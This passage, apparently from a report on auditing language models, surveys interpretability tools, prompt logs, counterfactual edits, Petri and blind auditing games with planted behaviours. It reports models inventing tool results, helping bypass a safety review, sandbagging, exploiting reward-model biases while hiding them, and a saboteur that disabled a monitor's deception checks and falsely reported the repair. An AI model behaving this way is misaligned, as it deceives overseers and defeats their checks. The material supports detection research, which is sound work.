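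Another experiment by Bazzani and Mossing comes closer to answering it. They gave Qwen3-8B office tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented a result without saying so. Some explanations of the activations behind these inventions contained phrases such as "mock license records". In transcripts with no invented result, the false alarm rate was only about 1%. The researchers knew independently that the results were made up, which is the kind of check that Šekrst and Geld ask for. However, the detection rate varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare versions of the method.

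They also showed that explanations can contain information that the audited model fails to report. Qwen3-8B was better at guessing an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group or a book's period from explanations of its own activations than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone than Qwen3-8B did from either source, so an auditor with access to such a model may learn more by having it read the transcript than by reading explanations.

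A higher reconstruction score doesn't necessarily mean a better auditing tool. Results on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the explanations became less likely to reveal how the model had solved a maths problem or when a book was written, even as the reconstruction kept improving. The verbaliser probably replaces such information gradually with details that improve the reconstruction more. Secret words, by contrast, became easier to recover for most of the training. An auditor choosing between versions of the verbaliser should therefore test them on examples that resemble the audit question.

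Longer training hardly improved results on one test, and neither did any of the changes to the method. The test was to determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which depends on what the model would have done without the hint. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information of this kind. They cite a separate study in which explanations of activations were no better than the transcript alone for predicting how a changed prompt would affect the answer.

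## Evidence from prompts, outputs and logs

To test whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer, an auditor can delete the hint from the prompt and run the model again. This doesn't require access to weights or activations, so it works even with a model available only through an API. But the auditor needs the exact input from the first run, which usually includes much more than the customer saw.

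### What to keep for each answer

When asked for its surname in July 2025, xAI's model Grok 4 answered "MechaHitler". Simon Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the model had no surname, so it searched the web and found a viral meme about an incident a week earlier, when Grok had called itself MechaHitler. Someone who had only the question and the answer might instead conclude that xAI had trained the model on extremist material. A log of the search results would have shown which explanation was correct.

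To reconstruct an answer from the bank's assistant, an auditor would need these records:

| What to keep | What it could explain |
|---|---|
| The full prompt context, exactly as the model received it | An answer that follows an instruction the customer never saw |
| Retrieved passages and their scores | A refund promised under the outdated 2023 policy |
| Tool calls and their results | A wrong balance that came from the account system |
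| Model version, and the server that handled the request | A change after an update, or on some servers only |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature and reasoning effort | Answers that vary more than they did in testing |
| Safeguards in force, and the answer before filtering | A refusal that came from a filter, not the model |
| Version of the surrounding software | Earlier messages that the software dropped |

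Temperature is a number by which the software divides the token scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. If three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the top token's probability from 67% to 87%, so the answers vary less.

The server matters because two customers can ask for the same model and get different results. In August 2025, Anthropic began mistakenly sending about 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer prompts. A later change in how it distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour, according to InfoQ (2025). Customers' logs could not have shown which server had answered, so a bank that rents its model depends on the provider to record this.

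The surrounding software can also change an assistant's behaviour while the model stays the same. In spring 2026, users complained that Anthropic's Claude Code had got worse. Willison (2026) notes that the models did not cause the decline. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort to make answers faster. Anthropic had also introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. In April, it added a system-prompt instruction to be less wordy, which made the code worse, and removed the instruction four days later.

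An auditor could not have explained any of this from a log of questions, answers and model names. Stella Laurenzo, a user with much fuller records, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic's internal tests had missed all three problems, partly because its staff were using different versions of the software.

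### What the prompt record settled about Grok

On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in replies on the social network X, even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics. In a statement reported in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation early that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI could trace the behaviour to one edit in the record of prompt changes, so it had no need to look for a cause in the weights. The incident also exposed a failure of an ordinary control, because whoever made the change had got around the review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised to publish its system prompts from then on.

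The published prompt was an unreliable guide to the next incident. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added a public instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler, and an outsider could reasonably have blamed the new instruction.

xAI's investigation blamed other text. Late on July 7, a software update had added a set of old instructions to what Grok received, and they stayed in use for 16 hours. xAI ran experiments to find which lines were responsible, and identified three. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. xAI concluded that these lines made Grok echo extremist views in the posts it was answering (Engadget's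 *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the explanation).

If this account is right, an auditor needs the text the software assembled for each request, because an approved or published prompt may leave some of it out. But the account came from the company under investigation, whose statement gave no figures for the experiments. The new public line might also have contributed. An auditor with the logs could test that by running the same posts with the old instructions alone, the new line alone, both, and neither.

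### Changing one part of a prompt

A test like this is a counterfactual prompt edit, in which the auditor changes one part of a prompt and resamples to measure whether that part caused the behaviour. The matched loan applications that differ only in a surname are another example. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated the method in a pipeline called CHIVE. Karvonen also led the earlier work on activation oracles. CHIVE has four steps:

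1. **Sample.** The pipeline sends thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, to the model under study and collects 30 answers to each.
2. **Screen.** Another language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for deciding whether an answer shows the behaviour.
3. **Investigate.** An agent tests possible causes with 5 to 15 edits. It draws 30 new answers for each edit, and a separate model applies the yes-or-no question to every answer.
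4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

The question stays the same throughout, so the agent can't redefine the behaviour to suit its results.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing a function, randomNum, with parameters named max and min. The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) gives a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers, typically giving it as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Gemma evidently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

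Single lines in a system prompt caused some of the behaviors. One model helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review, and the agent traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". Another model invented a file name because a rule allowed it to write only a tool call. Without the rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing.

With 30 answers to each version and a true rate near 50%, chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to 25 percentage points (1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5/30) ≈ 0.25). The fall from 87% to 3% in the randomNum case is far larger. But an auditor looking for discrimination would often need to detect smaller effects. If a Polish surname lowered the loan assistant's approval rate from 80% to 75%, the auditor would need about 1,100 answers to each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Spreading those answers over many pairs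 of applications would be better, because one pair shows only how the assistant treats that case.

An investigation using Opus costs about one to two dollars in fees, excluding the cost of running the model under study. Cheaper investigators succeeded for less than a tenth of that price. Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured effects of the edits as established. They expect many of the agent's explanations, even ones that sound compelling, to be partly wrong or to miss important causes.

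### Whether activation tools can predict the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues also used these experiments to test activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. They gave a language-model agent a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it to estimate the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. They had already measured each edit's effect, and used only edits that had shifted the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15.

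Some agents had only the transcript. Others could also use one of the tools up to five times on the model under study, but they couldn't edit the prompt or steer the model, since that would have amounted to running the experiment. These are the AUROCs on 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B, by the model that served as the agent:

| What the agent had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
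| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and both autoencoders made Gemini's predictions significantly worse. The researchers also found no benefit on Qwen3-8B or with different numbers of tool calls. They had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings, without success.

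The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output contained an explicit statement of the link for only three. Vaguer clues were more common, but adding them to the transcript-only predictions raised the AUROC by just 0.001, so they mostly repeated what the agent could already read in the transcript.

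The output also made agents more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's explanations often mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is a famous streamer, so the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

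Karvonen and colleagues point out that nobody needs to predict an edit's effect when they can run the edited prompt. The test is a proxy for questions that no clean edit can answer, such as whether unstated evaluation awareness caused a behaviour, and the tools might perform differently on those questions. Some effects may be impossible to predict from the original prompt, so it is also unclear how well any method could do. The activations may not contain the causal link, or current tools may be unable to extract it. The researchers also excluded behaviours that were rare or had no concrete cause, though including those with no concrete cause didn't change the result.

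The same tools have done better on planted behaviours, which often show up as a concept absent from the prompt. The cause of an ordinary error is usually in the prompt, along with many other possible causes.

An auditor may not need a natural language autoencoder even to suggest hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues described four behaviours to two older Claude models without mentioning the causes, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had identified with the help of their autoencoder. For each behaviour, each model's first three guesses included the cause at least 60% of the time. An auditor trying to explain a specific behaviour may therefore need more help choosing between hypotheses than finding them.

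*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, October 2026) argues that activation methods can still complement the text. The researchers asked two models whether the writer of a post about an ethical dilemma was in the wrong, with and without a sentence from the user suggesting so. The suggestion lowered a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, but a keyword search found acknowledgments of it in only 113 of 500 answers. Gemma 4's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 72.6%, and the search found just four answers that acknowledged the suggestion.

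Im and colleagues ran the same answer through the model with both prompts and compared the probabilities of each next token, which avoids the random variation that comes from sampling new answers. They then replaced activations from one run with those from the other, at the question and at "filler" tokens such as line breaks. This moved the probabilities 16% to 19% of the way towards those of the other prompt, at least twice as far as replacing the same number of random activations did. They thus located part of the influence of a suggestion that the answers rarely mention. This doesn't contradict the CHIVE result, because they had both versions of the prompt and did not have to predict what an edit would do. They also studied only one kind of suggestion in one setting.

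Training a model to answer questions about its own behaviour may be more promising. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds a separate "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B and trains it only for accuracy. The observer had an average AUROC of 0.907 on five tests, including tests for flattery and cheating on programming tasks, compared with 0.828 for an outside model that read the transcripts and 0.796 for an activation oracle.

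Researchers disagree about whether a model has an advantage in describing itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same data and found that each predicted the other's behaviour as well as its own. In the observer study, two larger outside models trained on the observer's data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which the researchers take as evidence of such an advantage. But the outside model without this training scored well above both, so the training may have suited the two models badly.

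### Automated behavioural audits

Counterfactual edits help once somebody has noticed a problem. To look for unreported problems, an auditor can use Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. It starts from a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to test. For the bank, this could be "A customer going through a divorce tries to get her husband's account balance."

A language model called the auditor turns the seed into a test. It invents the customer, writes a system prompt for the target model, sends messages and makes up the results of any tools the target uses, such as an account lookup. If the target refuses, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. A conversation lasts up to 30 turns by default. A third model, the judge, then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, such as flattery or concerning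 behaviour, and cites the messages that support each score. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documents the current version, which has more than 170 seeds. Anthropic's first release came with results for 111 seeds and 14 models.

Later versions are mainly designed to make the tests more realistic, because models often recognise them as tests. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced a filter that checks each of the auditor's actions and sends back any that seem implausible to be rewritten. The filter and more detailed seeds together lowered stated evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. But the more realistic tests also hid opportunities for misbehaviour among mundane material, and some models missed them, so a better score did not always mean better behaviour. The filter is now optional and off by default, so auditors should report whether they used it.

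Petri 3.0 separates the auditor and the target into components that users can change independently. An add-on called Dish tests a model inside the software that customers use, with its real system prompt and tools. In the Grok incidents, for example, a test with an invented prompt would not have revealed the effect of xAI's old instructions. Dish works with three programming tools, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI (Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*), so the bank would have to build something similar for its assistant. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the results don't come from a tool controlled by an AI company.

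Petri's scores are most useful for comparing models on the same seeds. Anthropic warns that the absolute values depend on how many seeds could plausibly bring out a behaviour, which is largely arbitrary. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to these scores because the seeds are not a random sample of customers' requests. Petri 3.0 also incorporates Bloom, a tool that measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour in automatically generated scenarios (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). That rate applies only to the generated scenarios, and the bank's customers may behave differently.

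### Which model is answering

An audit of a rented model also depends on the provider running the model it names. A provider could save money by compressing the model or by sending some requests to a cheaper one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a two-sample test for this, in which the auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model and compares the two sets of answers.

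They use the maximum mean discrepancy, which can also detect changes in embeddings, but they measure similarity by counting the positions at which two answers match. For example, "The fee is ten pounds" and "The fee was ten pounds" match in four of five words. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% for compressed or watermarked models, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much weaker when the only change was storing each weight in 16 bits instead of 32.

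In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit. They set the false-alarm rate at 1%, so they would have expected at most about 0.3 false alarms. The test flagged 11 services, including all of Perplexity's. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

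A flag does not prove that the provider used another model, because compression, a watermark or a mistake in the sampling settings can also change the answers. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers tested, and all of its services passed. The paper discloses this connection and adds that no provider learned of the results before publication.

Detecting a provider that replaces only some answers is harder, because honest providers also vary their settings. *API-TAIL*, published in October, tries to separate the two (*API-TAIL* (2026) comes from the company TokenRhythm Technologies). It runs each answer through a local copy of the claimed model and measures how surprising the answer is:

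z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √V

Here sₜ is the surprisal of token t (the negative logarithm of its probability), Hₜ is the expected surprisal at that position under the model's predicted distribution, and V is the sum of the variances of the surprisals. If the total surprisal is 61, the expected total is 40 and √V is 6, then z = (61 − 40)/6 = 3.5.

An honest provider's settings tend to raise or lower how surprising all the answers are together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that are unusually surprising. The method therefore picks the temperature at which the sum of the batch's z scores is closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. It flags the service if this count is higher than the claimed model would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

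On 26 services that appeared to be honest, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When about 10% of 200 requests went to a substitute, the power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 comparisons. The researchers also adapted Gao and colleagues' test and the rank-based uniformity test described in *DiFR* (2025) to allow for the same range of honest settings, but neither detected any 10% substitution.

*API-TAIL* had one serious failure, which occurred when the substitute was the previous version of Qwen, running on its developer's own platform with default settings. The test's power was zero at 10% substitution and only 7% at 25%. Doubling the number of requests to 400 didn't help at 10%. A provider might well choose an older version of the same model as a substitute.

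*API-TAIL* needs the claimed model's weights, which the auditor of a closed model won't have. If the bank buys access through a reseller, the auditor can compare the reseller's answers with those of the official service. *KBF* (2026) does this with questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also tries to identify any substituted model and estimate its share of the traffic.

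Neither comparison can show that the official service has stayed the same. To check this, the bank should save the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts when it approves the model, and later compare them with new answers to the same prompts. The prompts should look like ordinary customer messages so that the provider can't easily recognise the test.

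## Blind tests of auditing methods on models with planted behaviours

Researchers can use model organisms, whose flaws are known in advance, to test auditors as well as individual methods. In an auditing game, a red team trains such a model and keeps its flaw secret. A blue team then gets the model and tries to find the flaw.

The blue team must not know which behaviour was planted, because almost any method looks good to someone who knows the answer. A researcher who knows that a model favours one insurer will soon find a question, a layer or a feature that reveals the bias. An auditor without that knowledge would have to find it among thousands.

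### The hidden-objective game

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from reward models. A reward model is a program that imitates human ratings, and developers use its scores to fine-tune chat assistants. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, an assistant can learn to exploit them in ways that harm users.

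The red team first trained the model on invented documents, including news articles and paper abstracts, about an Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 biases in reward models. According to these documents, reward models preferred recipes with chocolate, even where it didn't belong, and marked down answers that recommended seeing a doctor. The red team then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide its reasons. The model also began to exploit the other five, as well as new biases described in a prompt, so it had evidently learned a general aim rather than 47 separate habits.

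Four teams investigated the model, which had an odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. To win, a team had to trace this habit to the reward-model biases and name more than 90% of those biases.

| Team | Access | What led to the answer | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | A feature that was active on a sentence about an AI model with concerning behaviours | 1.5 |
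| 2 | The same | A list of odd behaviours, then features linked to them | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Hints in the model's answers, and keyword searches of the training data | 10 |
| 4 | Black-box access only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

All three winning teams succeeded by finding the invented documents, which made up about 450 of the 4.5 million texts in the pretraining sample. Team 3 had the weights but never used them. It wrote the opening words of the model's answers, phrased as the model's private notes, and let the model continue. Some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for these terms when a search for a fictional person's name happened to turn up one of the documents.

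Team 3 therefore had outside-the-box access to the training data as its one decisive advantage over team 4. The comparison is rough, since there was only one team of each kind and team 4's members came from outside Anthropic. The three wins are also not independent, because teams 1 and 2 started as one team. A member in New York found the answer in 90 minutes, before most of the others had woken up in California, so the organisers split the team to let the rest carry on.

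Team 1's success is weaker evidence for sparse autoencoders than it first appeared, because Marks and colleagues also found one of the invented documents with a simpler method. They embedded the sentence that team 1 had used and searched the training data for the nearest texts, and the document ranked 20th. This search doesn't use the audited model, so team 1's feature may have reflected only a similarity of subject. The sparse autoencoder did better than the search when the starting point was an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with unexpected chocolate. In ordinary conversations, two features linked to the biases were also active on more than 90% of the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. That is better evidence that the autoencoder had detected something the model had learned, although by then the researchers knew what to look for.

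Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B. Two black-box methods that had sometimes worked on the original model almost never worked on the new one. One method has the model write the user's messages. The other, which had revealed the biases in 11.4% of samples from the original model, has it complete a text that describes the assistant in the third person. A public sparse autoencoder that had never processed the invented documents had a feature that became active where the model exploited a bias. But in the unaltered Llama that feature responds mostly to chemistry and technology, so a blind auditor could easily have ignored it, though the researchers did not run a blind game to test this.

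### Agents as auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but a language model can start afresh every time. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced an investigator agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out an audit by itself. The agent solved the hidden-objective game in 13% of runs, and often failed because it stuck to an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

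If ten independent runs each succeed 13% of the time, at least one will succeed 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75), but pooling them also requires recognising the right report among the wrong ones. Anthropic used this game to develop the agent, so the agent may do better here than it would on an unfamiliar model.

These agents relied on the training data as the human teams had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents, but failed with one trained without them. The researchers tested whether natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text, could work without the documents. They trained one of these and a sparse autoencoder on general text only, and gave both to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no knowledge of the original game.

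Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, with no training data to search, the agent found the cause in 12% to 15% of runs when it had the natural language autoencoder and in less than 3% without it, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found explanations that described this as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

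A real auditor might not do as well, because the result depended on which layer the activations came from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier work on the hidden-objective model had located a feature for reward-model bias. The output of autoencoders trained on a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not reward models. After hand-grading 22 reports, the researchers also extended the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, which the old rules had undervalued. This was reasonable, but it makes the result harder to compare with the 13% from 2025.

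More access didn't always help. Agents that could search only the pretraining data often found the invented documents almost immediately, and for them the natural language autoencoder was nearly a distraction. Agents that also had the fine-tuning data did worse, because they assumed the problem came from that data and spent most of their searches on it.

### The sandbagging game

A model sandbags when it performs below its real ability on a test. If it does this on a test of hacking skills, a regulator may conclude that it is safe to release when it isn't. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game on sandbagging that the UK AI Security Institute led.

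The red team supplied five models. Cedar and Oak were sandbagging, and a password restored their performance, which proved that they still had the ability. Baobab, Maple and Yew were sound, although some had odd but harmless habits. The auditors could compare each model with a weaker one that they knew to be sound. They had 160 person-hours for the first phase, in which they could read transcripts, change prompts and use probes. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, they could also train the models. These were their overall estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging:

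| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound | 95% | 95% |

After phase one, the auditors were right only about Oak, and they wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". After phase two, they were right about Cedar and Maple but wrong about Oak. Their high confidence figures are probably exaggerated, since to win they had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging. Five models are also too few to show that the auditors did worse than guesswork, since someone who tossed a coin for each model would get one or none right 19% of the time.

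Reading transcripts led mostly to false alarms. An analysis agent thought Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test was suspicious because it was so close to half. Yew was in effect a copy of the sound comparison model, but the auditors expected it to be more capable and treated its ordinary mistakes as signs of sandbagging. In an easier trial game, reading transcripts had exposed one of two sandbagging models, with no false alarms. Changing the prompt was no more reliable in the main game. The auditors expected a sandbagging model to improve more than a sound one, but even unrelated prompts improved some sound models as much as they improved Cedar.

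The probes were more useful than the auditors realised. Cedar was the only model whose deception scores were consistently high across many tests. But harmless habits of speech also set off the probes on Baobab and Oak, and Maple scored high compared with a small control set of ordinary conversations, though not when Taylor and colleagues later used a larger and more varied set. The auditors had tested each probe by telling the model to underperform and checking whether the deception score rose. Oak's probe failed this test, so they rightly ignored it. But they weren't convinced that a probe that passed had learned to detect deception, and they gave little weight to the correct result for Cedar.

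After the game, the researchers also examined the two sandbagging models with sparse autoencoders. Some of the most active features concerned programming errors, hedging and refusal. But on the same tests, the most active feature in the unaltered Llama was about refusing unethical requests, and a blind auditor might have found that just as suspicious.

The most effective method was to fine-tune the audited model on a single correct answer from a stronger model and measure how much its score on that test rose. This restored Cedar's full performance and convinced the auditors that it had been sandbagging. They ran out of time before trying the method on Oak's hacking tasks, where it would have raised the score by about 35 percentage points. They had trained Oak on examples from other tests, but that did not help with hacking.

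A higher score after training doesn't prove sandbagging, because training can also improve a model that isn't sandbagging. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, and the comparison model gained as much on a reasoning test. The gain can also overstate how much ability a model was hiding. Training raised Oak's hacking score by 35 points, but its password raised it by only 13, so most of the gain from training was not hidden ability that the password could unlock.

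Removing sandbagging may therefore be easier than detecting it. To find out what a model can do, an auditor can train it on a correct answer and report the higher score, without having to decide why the first score was lower. This requires permission to train the model and someone who can supply a correct answer. Taylor and colleagues caution that models with a password may respond to such training more readily than a model whose sandbagging was not planted.

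### Saboteurs that did not hide

Auditors do much better when a model has not been trained to conceal its behaviour. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign versions. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur made the monitor's checks for deception return empty results and reported that the monitor was fixed.

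Anthropic's version of the automated testing tool Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from roughly 700 seed instructions. A researcher had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two benign models.

Petri's overall scores and summaries identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always described the sabotage correctly, but they were easy to miss among thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder problems. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The bank's auditor should do the same, because an average over 2,000 conversations can look normal even if ten of them are alarming.

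### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, *AuditBench*, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has a different combination of one of 14 planted behaviours, one of two ways of planting it, and one of two kinds of training against confession. The behaviours include flattering every user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The planting used either documents that described the behaviour or conversations that demonstrated it. The milder training against confession gave the model examples of answers that revealed nothing, and the stronger kind also penalised confessions.

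An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 audits. One set allowed only chat, and each of the others added one more tool. After each audit, the agent submitted ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour.

| What the agent had besides chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
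| Text completion, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Generation of the user's messages, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Control of the answer's opening words, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues plain text outside the chat format in which it was trained to hide the planted behaviour. None of the three best tools requires access to weights or activations, but an ordinary chat window doesn't offer these tools, so the bank would need a provider that does.

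How the researchers had trained the model mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models that had learned from documents and had the milder secrecy training, compared with 22.2% for models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger secrecy training. In the latter group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve made the results worse. Text completion was so effective overall because it found 83% to 87% of the behaviours in models trained on documents, which are plain text.

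Tools that use the model's internals followed the same pattern. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the milder secrecy training. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and given the milder secrecy training, and lowered success by nearly four percentage points on models given the stronger secrecy training.

Tools also differ in which behaviours they detect, and an average doesn't show this. With chat alone, the agent detected a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. With the Petri summaries, the figures were 37 and 41 respectively. An auditor who has the resources for both would do better to run them separately than to choose the one with the higher average.

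### Evidence that the agent did not use

One of Sheshadri and colleagues' main findings is a tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool can produce good evidence without making the agent's audits more successful. Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool. For example, it never tried text completion in two thirds of the audits in which it had to write its own prompts. When a second model wrote varied prompts automatically, text completion became the best technique in the study.

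A tool can also lead the agent away from better lines of inquiry. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and many of their questions followed up ideas from Petri that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. Steering towards honesty was even more misleading, because the steered models often produced false confessions, which the agent then spent its time investigating.

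In other cases, the agent had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. A sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became peppier as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

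The tools did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent detected this in one of 16 audits with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features about regulation helped it choose questions. It succeeded in 14 audits with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. This was a favourable case, as the researchers had used that model while developing their tools.

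The benchmark makes auditing look easier than it is, because it gives credit for the best of ten guesses and all 56 models have something to find. With no clean models, the results can't give a false-alarm rate, although false alarms were the main problem in the sandbagging game. However, Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of the evidence their tools provide.

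### Training a model to confess

The tools in that comparison work on the audited model without further training, but researchers have since got better results by adding some. The self-reporting method in *Introspection Adapters* outperformed every black-box and white-box tool on AuditBench. Its adapter was trained on other models with planted behaviours, so it may work best on flaws planted in a similar way. In *WaXup* (2026), a self-reporting method quickly memorised the 520 models it was trained on. Averaging the weights of several models to create new training examples made it better at reporting the behaviours in AuditBench's models.

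Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained a fresh copy of Llama on each of 14 AuditBench models' answers to ordinary questions, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Under a system prompt that pressed for disclosure, the original models described their hidden behaviour in 22% of answers, and the new models did so in 65%. The new models had apparently learned the behaviour faster than they learned to hide it. An auditor who didn't know the behaviour could identify at least its topic from three answers in 78% of cases for the new models, compared with 38% for the originals.

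They also checked for false confessions by training a copy on the answers of a model with no planted behaviour. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at most 1.5% of the copy's answers matched the behaviour. The figure was 16.5% for each of the other two, self-promotion and seeking an emotional bond with the user. When pressed to name a goal, the copy often made one up about keeping users engaged. The bank's auditor should run the same control before treating a confession as evidence. The method worked much worse on models with the stronger secrecy training, and when the copy started from a different pretrained model.

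### When a model's internals helped

The studies conflict less than their main results suggest, because auditors had to find different things in each. In the hidden-objective game, the auditor had to find one idea behind dozens of behaviours. That idea almost never appeared in the model's answers, so explanations of its activations could reveal something that a transcript did not. Most of the behaviours in AuditBench appear in the answers once someone asks the right question, so asking many varied questions helps an auditor more. Activation tools were also no help in the CHIVE experiments, where the cause of an ordinary error was usually visible in the prompt.

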